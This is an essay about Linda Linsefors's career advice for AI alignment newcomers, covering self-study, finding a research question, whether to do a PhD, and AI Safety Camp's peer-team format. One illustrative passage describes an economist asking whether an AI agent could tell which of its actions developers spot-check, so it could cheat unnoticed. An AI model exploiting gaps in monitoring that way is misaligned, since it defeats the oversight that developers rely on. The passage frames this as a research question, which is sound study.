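# Linda Linsefors's advice to newcomers to AI alignment research

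## Linda Linsefors and the sources of the advice

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them and to keep those systems from causing harm as they become more capable. AI safety is a broader term that also covers policy and strategy, though people in the field often use both terms loosely. *AI safety technical research career review*, a career guide, describes the technical side as a search for ways to prevent AI systems "from carrying out dangerous behaviour", and suggests that a newcomer needs a quantitative background and should probably enjoy programming. Linda Linsefors, a Swedish physicist, began studying AI safety around 2017. She has since spent much of her time helping other people enter the field, first by starting a research programme called AI Safety Camp (AISC), then by working for the organisation AI Safety Support, and throughout by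 writing forum posts and comments.

Someone who wants to become a physicist hardly needs this kind of help. They can take a degree and then a PhD, which Linsefors (2020), in *Should you do a PhD?*, calls "an entry level research job – nothing more, nothing less". A professor supervises the PhD, and the field has a stock of agreed problems to work on. When Linsefors arrived in alignment research, few professors worked on it, few universities taught it, and researchers had not settled what the main questions were. Participants in the first AISC, in 2018, could choose agent foundations (roughly, the mathematics of what it is to be an agent with goals), machine learning safety, policy and strategy, or human values. A person trained in one of these would have been more or less a beginner in the others.

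Mentors, experienced researchers who guide a newcomer's work over time, were the hardest thing to find. *AI Safety Research Camp* (2018), the proposal by Linsefors and her fellow organisers for the first camp, describes the small number of experts available to train newcomers as a bottleneck for the whole field. The organisers thought they could get an expert for a session or two of several hours, but that anything ongoing would be harder. Junior positions, paid research posts open to people with little research experience, were also hard to find. The remaining option was independent research, done outside any employer or university and funded by grants, savings or another job. Newcomers can start this without permission, but no one is responsible for noticing if they have chosen a bad question.

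Some of this persists. In *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI Safety folk often or sometimes feel*, a 2024 survey of people in Australia and New Zealand who worked in AI safety or hoped to, respondents rated the lack of well-paid local jobs (3.11 on average) and the lack of mentorship (3.03) as almost equal barriers. The sample was small (20 aspirants and 17 people already in such a role) and came from a region far from the field's centres, so it is weak evidence of how a newcomer in London or San Francisco fares.

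### From physics to AI safety

Linsefors did her PhD in theoretical physics at Université Grenoble Alpes, on loop quantum gravity, one of the attempts to describe gravity in quantum terms. She got along well with her supervisor, but in 2022 she told a prospective student considering Grenoble that she had never learned enough French for a real conversation, had gone without a social life for more than two years, and had eventually left to finish her thesis from Sweden. She advised him to pick an English-speaking country, or a small one where most people speak good English.

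After the PhD she studied AI and AI safety online for about a year. Her biography in the camp proposal of February 2018 says she was working at the Integrated Science Lab in Umeå, in northern Sweden, on tools for analysing how information flows through networks, and hoped to move to AI safety full time. In a later comment, Linsefors recalls that the research groups Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, all had public reading guides by 2017. She used CHAI's and found it very useful.

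As Linsefors and a co-author recount in *The first AI Safety Camp & onwards* (June 2018), she had been trying to figure out how to find AI safety researchers to work with. In November 2017 she went to Effective Altruism Global in London to look for a "multiplayer solution", one that would also help other people in her position. (Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time; many early AI safety researchers came through it.) She tried out ideas on people in the conference corridors until she had a vague plan to rent a venue and invite others to come and attempt research together.

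The team came together partly by luck. Tom McGrath, a mathematics PhD student at Imperial College, overheard Linsefors describing the idea at an open office hour of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, and wanted to explore it. Later, while couchsurfing, she met Remmelt Ellen, who ran operations for Effective Altruism Netherlands. They started a Facebook group and a form for registering interest, and Nandi Schoots and David Kristoffersson found the group and joined the first organisers' call. The core team formed within a week. The organisers wanted to attend the event themselves, and going by the biographies in the proposal, they were newcomers to AI safety or close to it, with none holding a permanent research post in the field.

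The organisers planned a pilot for 12 people in a rented apartment on Gran Canaria in April 2018. Thirty-two people applied, most of them strong candidates, so the team booked an entire hostel and ran the full camp three months earlier than intended. Two organisations and a few private donors covered the cost of €11,572. Most of the organisers were exhausted afterwards and had no plans to lead another camp soon, and some participants took over the second camp, in Prague. AISC has continued since as a programme in which small teams of mostly new researchers work on an AI safety project.

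In 2019 Linsefors ran AI safety workshops at the EA Hotel, a house in Blackpool that offered researchers free accommodation. By 2021 she was at AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field and had come out of conversations at the camp, according to *Funding Case* (Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch, 2024). She often notices resources that the people who need them have not heard of. When she gave career advice, for example, she found that most of the people she talked to did not know that the curriculum of AI Safety Fundamentals, by then a well-known introductory course, was free for anyone to study alone.

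At some point Linsefors moved from Sweden to London and joined a group house of effective altruists. There she got to know the person whose guidance, by her account, let her get a grant. She told this story in reply to a post that had played down the value of networking. She thought only someone living in the San Francisco Bay Area, or possibly London, could have written that post. She presents her story as no more than a single case, but it shows why she is wary of advice from people who already have contacts. She has also corrected someone else's claim that she worked for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. She has only attended two of its workshops.

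Her time as an AISC organiser had gaps. She was not organising in the year that Neel Nanda, now a prominent researcher in the field, was a mentor there. From January 2023 to August 2024, she posted the calls for participants and project leaders, as the dated list of her EA Forum posts shows. Money was short for much of this period. *Funding case: AI Safety Camp 10* (2023) reports that in June 2023 the organisers had to freeze a year's worth of salary for three staff, and that their operations coordinator had to leave.

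According to the December 2024 funding case for the eleventh edition, Linsefors was taking a break from organising but staying on as an adviser. Remmelt and colleagues asked donors for enough money to hire someone else to do her tasks. She stayed involved in events, announcing MAISU, a "minimal" AI safety unconference (a conference whose participants supply the programme), in a forum post in March 2025. But most of what she has published since then is research.

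That research belongs to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) works out how many small computations a network can pack into a limited number of neurons, and corrects errors in an earlier version of the mathematics. Her co-author, Lucius Bushnaq, is also a former physicist and thinks he might well never have entered the field without AISC. In July 2026 Linda and Phil published an argument that a common training objective, mean squared error, gives a network no incentive to use superposition, which means storing more features than there are neurons. The post grew out of experiments of hers that had not worked as expected. She says an older paper had already reported the problem, but she had read it too long ago to remember. She was about a year into teaching herself the subject when she proposed the camp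 in 2018, and by 2026 she was giving advice as a working researcher.

### The texts in order of date

Linsefors has not gathered the advice in one place. The main texts are these:

- February 2018: in *AI Safety Research Camp*, six organisers set out the plan for a first camp, ask for comments and invite applications.
- June 2018: in *The first AI Safety Camp & onwards*, Linsefors and her co-author tell future organisers, advisers and donors how it went.
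- July 2020: Linsefors wrote *Should you do a PhD?* for people who kept asking whether the diploma was worth several years of their lives.
- May 2021: Linsefors (2021), in *AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses*, answers the wish lists that people had entered in a survey by AI Safety Support. She first sent the answers to the respondents as an email.
- March 2023: Linsefors (2023), in *Reflections on applications, rejections and feedback*, takes up the question of why organisations so rarely tell applicants the reason for a decision.
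- Early 2024, in the version she was then updating: "Lots of Links", a page of AI Safety Support, directs newcomers to resources such as career coaching. During the update Linsefors came across a post by someone who had offered coaching, and asked whether they still did so and wanted to be listed.
- 2024 onwards: in comments on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site where much alignment work appears, she answers particular people and argues about how training programmes and funding work.

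Two shorter posts, "Projects I would like to see" (September 2023) and "My guess for the most cost effective AI Safety projects" (January 2024), give her opinion on what others should work on. She also opened two of the 2019 workshops with a one-day sprint through machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Years later she wrote that it "might have been recorded", but she had no idea where a recording would have ended up, so people can now consult only her written advice.

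### An organiser's evidence

These texts record what one person noticed while running programmes, reading applications and talking to people who wanted in, rather than the results of studies. An organiser sees some things very well, and Linsefors counts what she can. For the edition of AISC with a deadline of 17 November 2024, she had 172 applications when the last day began. Her rule of thumb, from earlier events, is that the total doubles on the final day, which gave a forecast of 344, and 356 arrived on time. She also sorted the applicants by country and found that 25 out of 370 were from Africa.

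I would be easy to let that precision rub off on the career advice, where it does not belong.

An application form reaches only people who have already heard of the camp, and organisers can't see what accepted participants would have done if rejected. Linsefors bases her claims about what helps newcomers on conversations and her own career. When a critic depicted the field's training programmes as a funnel, with each one feeding the next, she objected that "if you actually talk to people their story is not this linear". Anecdotes are fair evidence here, since a few exceptions are enough to undermine a strictly linear model, but they are much weaker support for a claim that one route works better than another.

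She also has a stake, because she founded a camp for teams of newcomers and can be expected to think well of newcomers working in teams. But her advice to individuals is less partisan than that might suggest. Over the winter of 2024–25, when a particle physicist was wondering how to switch fields, Linsefors discussed MATS, a selective full-time programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, and SPAR, which she thought might fit better around a job. Neither programme is hers. She added that he could skip training programmes and just start reading.

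Linsefors's comments need more careful reading than her posts, because she writes them quickly. In one thread she criticised Open Philanthropy for reducing a grant after another funder had promised money to the same project. She had misunderstood the order of events, and she publicly said so and apologised, so the first comment is misleading on its own.

In 2018 the organisers were trying to work around a shortage of experts, and they had 32 applicants. By December 2024 Remmelt and colleagues, including Linsefors, reported 405 applications for the tenth edition. They wrote that many programmes now trained newcomers and that the bottlenecks had shifted to money for salaries and the management of organisations. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* similarly warns that new programmes have appeared since the AI Safety Support survey of early 2021 and that people might answer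 differently today. Linsefors's 2021 replies to that survey therefore describe a field with fewer programmes for newcomers.

The number of jobs has changed too. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) advertised more than 300 AI safety roles on the organisation's job board that September, and told readers that they did not need ten years of experience to contribute. Less than a year earlier, Linsefors had strongly recommended that the particle physicist keep his current income, given the state of funding. The two are compatible, since a role on a job board need not be a research post, let alone a junior one. But her warning was explicitly about funding at the time, and such advice can go out of date within a year. Her advice about choosing a supervisor, or about living for two years in a place where you cannot hold a conversation, will probably last much longer.

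## Self-study, choosing a question and the PhD

### Help that already existed

In early 2021 AI Safety Support asked people interested in AI safety what would make them more efficient, and invited them to write a wish list. Linsefors and her colleagues shared the survey as widely as they could, and most of the people who answered had never dealt with the organisation before. She estimated from the timing of the responses that half came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Many respondents had probably discovered the subject online, and may not have known anyone they could ask about it.

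Linsefors left the organisation a few months later and never analysed the data. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* later split the answers by whether people worked in industry or academia. The question about what information they were missing had answers from 38 people in industry and 27 in academia, and the question about what would help them had answers from 89 in industry and 31 in academia. Academics were much keener on reading lists, overviews and ideas for problems, while people in industry wanted jobs, internships and fellowships. With 27 academics, one person changes the result by almost four percentage points, so only the large differences are informative.

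In a comment on the analysis, Linsefors recalled that a substantial fraction of respondents had wanted help that already existed. She couldn't remember how many, but thought it was "something in the range 20%-70%". She wrote this at least a year and a half after the survey, and the range is too wide to show whether they were a majority.

Her replies to the wish lists in 2021 give some idea of what she meant. One person wanted online courses with quizzes and tests. A project to build one had run out of money, but its finished lessons and quizzes still worked. Another wanted a searchable, frequently updated database of AI safety papers, and Linsefors knew of two, one easier to search and the other updated more often. A third wanted academic journals. There were none, but she thought the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, was better: "Peer-review sucks, and journals don't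 even have a comment section." She added that some people she respects disagree.

The page of links is a more lasting answer to the same problem. By 13 December 2024 it listed more than a dozen courses and reading lists for self-study, as well as training programmes, grants, research agendas and podcasts. Linsefors intends it for looking up something specific. She tells newcomers who feel overwhelmed to contact AI Safety Quest, which offers personal guidance, or to look at the highlighted links and ignore the rest. Some of her notes could save beginners time, such as her warnings that MIRI's Research Guide is really a study guide and that OpenAI's course Spinning Up teaches AI but not AI safety.

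She maintains the page only sporadically, so the December 2024 version still listed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed that April. A list also can't help people who never find it, and those who do still have to choose among a dozen courses. In *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI Safety folk often or sometimes feel*, the August 2024 survey, respondents rated confusion about which skills they needed at 2.72 out of 5 as a barrier, just behind jobs and mentorship. Reading lists were already plentiful by then, so for this kind of confusion the referral to a person looks more useful than the links. When someone asked in 2021 how to get into AI safety, Linsefors replied that it depended on where they were starting from, and offered to talk.

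### Questions first

Another respondent wanted employers to publish the qualifications they look for in a safety researcher. Linsefors answered that no one knows exactly what a safety researcher needs to know, although some people have made educated guesses. She suggested that newcomers study just enough to come up with questions, then study whatever they need to answer them.

Linsefors's first step ends as soon as a newcomer finds a question, which then determines what to study. Many newcomers instead plan to learn linear algebra, probability theory, machine learning and reinforcement learning before starting research. But there is always another prerequisite, and without a question they can't tell which chapters to skip.

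She gave hiring as the reason, since she thought the most important factor in getting a research job was having your own ideas and opinions about what research to do. She noted that even internships often require a research proposal. Someone who has finished four courses and has no idea what to do next will struggle to write one. This was her impression in 2021, and she gave no figures for it. Her view also fits some jobs better than others. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that many company labs and non-profits hire people to carry out someone else's agenda. For these jobs, engineering skill may well count for more than an original question.

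Linsefors had already tried something like this method with a group. The four-day workshop in Blackpool described in *Learning-by-doing AI Safety Research workshop* (Linsefors, 2019) set aside two days for trying to solve AI safety. Participants needed no prior knowledge of AI safety and could skip the machine learning sprint on the first day. Linsefors had studied independently for about two years and interned at MIRI. Her co-teacher, Davide Zagami, had studied for about one year.

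A participant describes the workshop in *TAISU 2019 Field Report* (2019). On the first full day, Linsefors withheld the field's existing ideas. Participants made an assumption about how AI would become dangerous, worked out what a solution would have to do, then changed the assumption and started again. After a couple of hours, they presented their sketches of solutions. On the second day, they listed the topics they had found they needed, such as decision theory and forecasting, and whoever understood a topic best gave an improvised talk on it. On the third day, they went back to sketching solutions.

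A person from another discipline may have to do all this without a workshop. One respondent to the 2021 survey believed economics had a lot to offer AI safety, but couldn't see any opportunities. Linsefors agreed other fields probably had a lot to offer and that no established approach built on them. She said the respondent would have to find their own research questions, which she admitted was hard.

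Suppose, for example, that an economist who has studied auditing reads a few introductory articles and learns that developers can't check everything an AI agent does. She already knows that if a worker gains *g* by cheating unnoticed and loses *p* when caught, and the employer checks a random fraction *q* of the work, then the worker loses on average by cheating when *q* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *p*). With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, the employer has to check more than a fifth of the work. This assumes that the worker can't tell which pieces the employer will check, so the economist wonders whether an AI agent could tell. She now has a question of her own, which completes the first step. For the second, she doesn't need to study computer vision, but she does need to learn how developers train agents with rewards, enough programming to run a small experiment, and what other people have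 written about monitoring.

A newcomer might not know whether her question is a good one. Someone may have answered it years ago, or the answer may make no practical difference. According to *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, newcomers who ask "Alignment to what?" are often just picking the easiest assumption to question, and so avoid hearing what someone in the field is trying to teach them. They have to learn from people who have already reached conclusions, while continuing to doubt those conclusions.

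Looking for a question that nobody is working on doesn't help much. In *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, Linsefors and Ace (2023) argue that a crowded problem can still have solutions that hardly anyone has tried. They were writing about charitable causes, though a newcomer could think about research topics in the same way. A commenter who works in biotechnology replied that in a crowded area, there are more grounds to suspect that a neglected solution has been left alone for a reason. A beginner is badly placed to tell whether a solution has been overlooked or deliberately avoided.

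The Blackpool workshop gives a little evidence on this. Two of the least experienced participants proposed building "compassionate" AI. The participant who wrote *TAISU 2019 Field Report* had been thinking about AI safety for nearly 20 years and found the idea compelling. While working out what it would mean for an AI to act compassionately, this participant rederived much of the original reasoning behind "Friendly AI", an early approach to the alignment problem. So the beginners had found an idea worth thinking about, but it was an old one, and it took someone with long experience to recognise it. This is one anecdote from an enthusiastic participant, and it doesn't cover what became of the beginners.

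The objection seems right about beginners' judgement, but I think it does less damage to the method than one might expect, because a question can direct someone's studies without being a good research question. The economist will learn how developers train agents even if her question is weak. How long she takes to discover the weakness matters more, since a year spent working alone on savings is a much bigger loss than two weeks. Commenters on *Getting started independently in AI Safety* suggest asking others for project ideas or reimplementing an existing paper. A beginner who reimplements a paper can compare her results with the published ones, so she has some chance of noticing a mistake. Peers can also catch some bad questions.

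### Reading alone or joining a programme

The physicist who asked about changing fields in the winter of 2024–25 was a PhD student working on quark models. The student knew they had no research question, but expected to start having ideas after working on the problem with somebody for a bit. MATS was the obvious option, but the student feared it would lead to "streetlight research", work that people choose because it is easy to do or to show, like looking for lost keys under the streetlight.

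Linsefors attributed much of the pressure towards such research to funding, since grants are short and people need visible results quickly to stay in the field. She thought MATS could be good for someone who treated it as exploration, but less so for someone in a hurry to get a job or grant directly afterwards. Because MATS also meant three months of full-time work, she suggested SPAR as an alternative. For reading alone, she recommended a list that Bushnaq maintained, which a newcomer would have had trouble picking out of a dozen.

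Other people in the discussion disagreed about MATS more sharply. One argued that it would use up the student's motivation and surround them with people who would keep pressuring them towards streetlight work after the programme ended. Another agreed that some MATS projects were pretty useless, but said a participant could still argue with others about the field's priorities and drop the project afterwards. A former MATS manager wrote that participants very often go on to different work, put the acceptance rate at about 4%, and advised applying to nearly every mentor. At that rate, even a strong applicant needs an alternative, and self-study is at least available to everyone.

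When 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations how people could best build their skills, they named BlueDot's introductory courses most often, followed by the Talos Fellowship and then MATS. That is a reason to take a BlueDot course, although the leaders may not have compared its graduates with people who studied alone. No route is likely to be quick. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* puts learning and job hunting together at about a year.

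### The PhD as a first job

The physics student already had an institution that would support them financially while they learned to do research, which was hard to find in AI safety. Linsefors asked whether the student could keep the position but spend the research hours on AI safety instead of physics. The student couldn't, because the offer required doing physics, though it allowed some flexibility to do other things on the side.

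In a July 2020 essay, Linsefors advised anyone confused by the question "Should I do a PhD?" to replace it with "Should I take an entry level research job?" She thinks you should do a PhD only if you want to do the work itself, never just so that you can do something else later. Many physicists had told her that they were freest to do research during their PhD, before teaching and bureaucracy took over their time, so a student who treats those years as a stepping stone might miss the best part of the career.

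Linsefors objects to spending years on work you don't want to do in return for a diploma. This is compatible with her 2021 answer, which seems to say the opposite. A respondent to the survey wanted positions that could serve as "stepping off points for an aspiring researcher", and she answered that this was exactly what a PhD is. Someone can want to do the work of a PhD and also expect it to lead somewhere, as people often do with a first job.

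The choice of PhD is also hard to undo. Linsefors warns that some universities won't take applicants who already have one, and she thinks, though she is very unsure, that a dropout would struggle to get a second chance. Waiting before you start usually does little harm, though she had heard that mathematics is an exception. So there is time to choose a supervisor carefully, which she considers probably the most important thing. Professors get their posts for their research skills, or sometimes by luck, and may be bad at managing people. She had heard that supervisors very commonly never have time for their students. Some also choose the student's projects or take credit for their papers.

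She advises applicants to bring up at the interview how much freedom and support they want, since it is better to find out then if the professor dislikes such questions. Asking the supervisor's current students, as readers of her draft suggested, is even better. If a programme lets students pick a supervisor later, applicants should check that it has at least one professor they would like to work with. She was writing from her time in Grenoble, and says the American system is significantly different. In 2023 a computer science PhD student added that supervisors in AI at top American universities normally put their names on their students' papers even if they have contributed very little, and that this doesn't harm the students because everyone expects it.

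Risto Uuk objected that credentials matter more than Linsefors suggested. He had found that people with PhDs held nearly 60% of research roles in European think tanks, and a larger share of the senior ones. He added that a PhD might also get you taken more seriously in policy discussions, and asked whether spending four to six years on one could be worth more than spending the same time working up from a junior role. Linsefors replied that almost half of the researchers didn't have a PhD, so anyone who wanted such a job should try to get one right away.

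This doesn't really answer him. An applicant needs to know how much a PhD improves their chances, and that depends on how many applicants have one. If 60% of the applicants have PhDs as well, the degree makes no visible difference. If only 20% do, an applicant with a PhD is six times as likely to get a job as one without. Neither of them knew what share of applicants have PhDs. Linsefors is more convincing when she says that people should do the research they want in the place where it mainly happens. She also pointed out that some universities award the degree for a body of published work, without a PhD programme, though she found that people disagree about whether this requires a supervisor.

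Gleave made a stronger case for the PhD in 2024. He doesn't recommend it for most roles, and thinks that people who want to become very good at carrying out research should join a great engineering team. He recommends it to people who want to come up with new research directions, because they have to learn which ideas are worth pursuing. Testing one idea can easily take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell immediately whether it is promising, so a student can propose an idea and get feedback every week. This feedback helps beginners learn to tell good questions from bad, and is a better reason to do a PhD than the credential. A PhD also comes with three to five years of funding.

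Someone who started a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany and then quit argues the opposite in *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*. The writer thinks that most academic papers have no effect on the world, and that academics often don't know which problems matter at the leading companies and lack the computing power for some experiments. Projects take months or years, and the student may see the supervisor only once a week. Gleave considers a weekly meeting fast feedback compared with working alone, where nobody may look at your ideas for months, while this writer considers it slow compared with working in a company team. Both could easily be right, in which case the answer depends on whether a newcomer's realistic alternative to a PhD is working alone or joining such a team.

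The two sides agree on some points. Gleave accepts that many PhD students suffer from poor mental health, but has the impression that independent researchers may be no better off. He also says a PhD does very little to teach students whether a result matters for safety. In *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, the former student grants that the freedom to try out ideas trains a researcher's judgement well, and that a PhD can be sensible for people who have tried and failed to get safety jobs. The sharpest practical difference is about leaving. Linsefors tells people to choose carefully because they may get only one chance, while the former student decided beforehand to treat the PhD as a trial, quit, and thinks many more people should.

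Gleave thought it typically took around five years to learn to set a research direction, and conceded that this looks unattractive to people who expect transformative AI sooner than that. One reader objected that AI arriving "within ten years" might arrive next year. Another replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every future, and that a PhD that made someone's research three times as good could be worth doing even if it halved the time they had left for research.

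The factor of three is only an example, but suppose it holds, that research can make a difference for another *T* years, and that a PhD takes five. Someone who starts at once produces *T* units of work. Someone who does nothing useful during the PhD and then works at three times the rate produces 3(*T* − 5), which is more only if *T* is above seven and a half. But if the PhD consists of safety research that is as useful as anyone else's, the total is 5 + 3(*T* − 5), which is more whenever *T* is above five. So a lot depends on whether the work in the PhD is worth doing in itself, which is close to what Linsefors was asking in 2020.

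### The old advice to study capabilities

The advice that many newcomers once received fails this test. Linsefors recalled in 2026 that about a decade earlier, when there were almost no training programmes, effective altruists told aspiring safety researchers to gain skills by doing a PhD in machine learning capabilities, the research that makes AI systems more powerful. They reasoned that so many people already worked on capabilities that a student's contribution would make no difference.

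She brings this up in a list of cases where she thinks people did the wrong thing because they underestimated their own power. She thinks people who want to affect the world should give extra weight to the possibilities in which they are powerful, because those are the ones where their actions matter. So a student who will probably discover nothing important should still think hard about what happens if they do. This is a fair reply to the claim that one student's work can't matter, but it doesn't settle the question. A student capable of an important discovery in capabilities might also have done unusually good safety work with the skills, and the comparison has to include both.

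There was also some disagreement about what counts as capabilities research. A commenter on *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned* gave the example of getting machine learning systems to learn from less data. This looks like capabilities work, but the commenter thought systems would need it to learn human values. According to *AI safety researcher career review*, people who understand the risks can also be useful on AI teams that don't focus on safety, where they can promote concern for it and may rise into management. By December 2024, Linsefors had become much more suspicious of this kind of work. Next to the link to the 80,000 Hours job board, she asked readers not to apply to capabilities labs such as OpenAI, and warned them not to assume that even the safety roles there were good.

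A student who wants to do safety research from the start needs a professor who will supervise it. In 2021 Linsefors suggested Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford, Toronto, MIT, Amsterdam and Cambridge, among others, but noted that there were still few AI safety professors. Some of the academics who would supervise such students have since left for industry.

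## Working in peer teams when mentors are scarce

Newcomers who can't find a professor can still work with each other, and Linsefors and her fellow organisers planned the first AISC around this. In *AI Safety Research Camp*, they proposed dividing about 20 people into teams of three to five who would mostly teach each other, and asking experts only for help that peers couldn't provide.

### What to ask an expert for

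The organisers thought an expert was most useful when a team was choosing its question and when it had a draft. At the start, an expert may know about unpublished work, has a sense of what other researchers find interesting, and can spot a hopeless approach before anyone spends a month on it. Once there is a draft, the expert can comment on it much as a peer reviewer would. In between, the team works without the expert, partly because the organisers wanted participants to become more independent than a PhD student with a supervisor.

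They estimated that an adviser would spend one or two sessions of several hours on the question, and about the same on the draft. If "several" means three, each team needs 6 to 12 hours of the adviser's time. If an expert instead gave each of four newcomers an hour a week for 12 weeks, that would take 48 hours, enough to advise four to eight teams of four, or 16 to 32 people. These figures are only an illustration, and they leave out the expert's preparation.

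Much of the time saved comes from advising people as a group. An expert who met all four together for an hour a week would spend 12 hours in total, no more than the upper estimate for the camp. But that expert would have to commit to meeting every week, whereas the organisers' plan suited someone who could only spare a few afternoons.

The team loses the feedback in between, which was Gleave's main reason for recommending a PhD. A team that goes wrong in the second week may not find out until the last. To limit the damage, the organisers wanted projects that a team could finish quickly, that several people could work on in parallel, and that stayed close to current work. For example, a team could take a question from the "future work" section of a recent paper, since at least one published researcher already thought it worth asking. The organisers admitted that this favoured incremental research,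 and hoped that participants would take more risks later.

### The first camp

The organisers accepted 25 of the 32 applicants, but four of those accepted couldn't come. The remaining 21 formed five teams, prepared online for about six weeks, and spent ten days together on Gran Canaria. The camp cost about €550 per participant, although the organisers were volunteers and paid for some things themselves.

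Each team decided how to prepare. Some divided the reading between them, while others wrote research proposals and got comments from senior researchers. Linsefors and her co-author reported the results in June. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, had funded one team to continue its work. Another team had written a blog post and was preparing its code for a public collection of safety tests, and a third was writing a paper. At least two participants had shifted their career plans towards AI safety, and eight others felt more motivated or confident about research. Many participants were already junior researchers, so these results provide little evidence about complete beginners.

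The organisers had hoped for three promising draft papers, and for three participants to get funding or a research post within a year. They considered the second goal met in less than a month, though a single grant to a team of three would be enough to meet it. They thought the goal for papers was plausible but too early to judge.

Finding advisers was difficult, even though the teams needed little of their time. Many senior researchers replied slowly, so if the organisers waited until the teams had topics, the answers might come too late. But if they wrote earlier, they would be asking people who specialised in something else. In the end the teams had to contact advisers themselves.

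Forming the teams was also confusing because the organisers accepted people on the condition that they found a team, which left them unsure whether they were really in. One team of five then split in two because its topic was too small, and the organisers recommended a maximum of four people per team in future.

### From brainstorming to research leads

The first five camps kept roughly this order, with the organisers accepting participants who then brainstormed ideas. In *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, written in early 2025, Linsefors called this process "kind of a mess" because it sometimes produced teams whose members only superficially wanted the same thing. The sixth camp relied on mentors. Since the eighth, in 2023, research leads have proposed the projects.

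A research lead first submits an idea, which doesn't have to be original. In September 2023, AI Safety Camp asked leads for some research experience, such as a year of a PhD or a previous camp, and guaranteed everyone who applied on time a call about their proposal. The organisers judge the plan after the lead has had a chance to improve it. They then publish the accepted plans, people apply to the ones they like, and each lead picks a team. The lead works on the project alongside everyone else, and one member acts as coordinator, scheduling meetings and checking on tasks.

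AI Safety Camp has increased the time it expects from team members. Its 2023 call asked for at least 5 hours a week, including meetings. For the eleventh edition, it expected 10 hours a week and attendance at weekly meetings. Over 13 weeks, the commitment rises from at least 65 hours to 130.

This format let the camp grow, mainly because the organisers no longer had to select every participant. In January 2024 Linsefors counted 133 participants in the ninth edition, which she and Remmelt Ellen were running alone. An assessment of the camp gives 130 without the research leads, and adding one lead for each of the 26 projects would bring the total closer to 160. For the tenth edition, in 2025, the leads accepted 192 of 420 applicants (46%). The eleventh ran from January to April 2026 with 27 public projects. Ellen and colleagues had hoped to host 40, with more than 150 people.

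Linsefors argues that a mentor speeds things up but isn't necessary, because otherwise AI safety could never have started. This shows that some people can manage without a mentor, but the people who started the field may have been unusually good at working without one. Her other reasons apply more directly to ordinary newcomers. She thinks senior people in AI safety have less know-how to pass on than senior physicists do, and that the field benefits when some junior people try out their own ideas. The point about know-how gets weaker as the field matures.

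In 2021 Linsefors told newcomers to start by finding a question. In the new format, ordinary team members join a project that already has one, so only the lead practises choosing. She accepts that this is a loss but thinks it was worth it. Some leads have ignored her warnings and let their teams help decide what to do. She would like more leads to do this, but only if they meet a higher standard, because she considers it a harder task.

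### Finding people to work with

Linsefors ranks learning by doing as the camp's most important benefit and meeting collaborators second. Someone with a project idea often doesn't know who might want to join, and those people haven't heard of the project. A shared list of projects attracts far more attention than a single project would. Members then work together for three months, which gives them a much better idea of whether they want to continue than a conversation at a conference would.

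Linsefors wrote that most AI Safety Camp projects end with the camp, though a few teams keep working together. Two years earlier, at the end of the eighth edition, AI Safety Camp (2023) reported that most of the 14 teams were continuing their work. Both can be true, since people who have just presented a project often intend to continue it. Linsefors's favourite exception is AI Standards Lab, which grew out of a project at the eighth edition.

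Linsefors thinks the camp became worse for networking when it moved online, because participants are usually too busy with their own project to meet other teams. In April 2025, the organisers asked all AISC teams to present their work at *MAISU*, an online unconference where outsiders could also give talks and host sessions. She has long valued this kind of event. At the first camp, participants organised hikes and a talk on the game-playing program AlphaZero, and she and her co-author recommended leaving room for such initiatives so that participants can supply whatever the organisers have missed. *AISU 2021*, the third AI Safety Unconference, was a six-day online event with Linsefors as the contact.

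In *Project Idea* (February 2023), Linsefors proposed hiring one person for a year and teaching them to run three or four online unconferences, each on a different cause within effective altruism (EA). The budget was $40,000–85,000. She believed online unconferences gave better value for money than any other type of event she knew, and that people who have already chosen a problem gain more from meeting others who work on it than from a general EA event. After bad experiences, she no longer wrote grant applications herself, so she invited someone else to submit one on her behalf.

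She made a broader case the following January, in *My guess for the most cost effective AI Safety projects*. Her first choice was online infrastructure that lets a small team serve many people, including AISC, the BlueDot courses and Apart's weekend research sprints. She considered aisafety.training, a volunteer-run list of events and programmes, the most useful link to give a newcomer. Her second choice was low-cost hubs outside London and the San Francisco Bay Area, because working alone is hard and rent in those two places is hard to afford. She expected hubs to be less cost-effective than online infrastructure but able to absorb more money. Her rankings were guesses made without calculating cost-effectiveness, and she disclosed that she was an organiser of AISC.

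### What participants say about mentors

Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher, interviewed participants and mentors for *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022). He was surprised that participants got so little from their mentors, and described the typical mentor as "an occasional shoulder angel plus useful proofreader". Before the interviews, he had guessed that about 35% of the camp's value came from signalling, or showing employers what someone can do. Afterwards, his impression was that 35% came from testing whether research suited people, 30% from signalling and 15% from the research itself.

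Most of the mentors hadn't put in many hours, so this is weak evidence for choosing peers over mentors. The interviews suggest that a little mentoring has a little value, but they don't show what a lot of it would do. The participants also weren't beginners. Most had studied alone or in local groups, and Steiner thought the camp was full of people who had been considering alignment for one to three years. He hadn't interviewed anyone from the latest edition, in which the mentors chose the topics.

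Linsefors found the post much later and commented that it fitted very well with her own view. She differs on testing fit, which she ranks only fourth and says she doesn't think about much. But Steiner wondered whether "testing the waters to make it easier to jump in" might be a better description, which is close to what she means by taking the step from studying to doing research.

One project in the tenth edition had the mentoring that most earlier teams lacked. Abram Demski, an established researcher in agent foundations, gave his team a weekly talk and met one-on-one with each of the four other members nearly every week. According to AI Safety Camp (2025), all four helped revise his paper, two became co-authors, and two were still meeting him regularly after the camp. This is the mentor-intensive arrangement from the illustration above, and it seems to have worked well. Demski was also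 developing his own research agenda, so he benefited from the time too.

### The dispute over research quality

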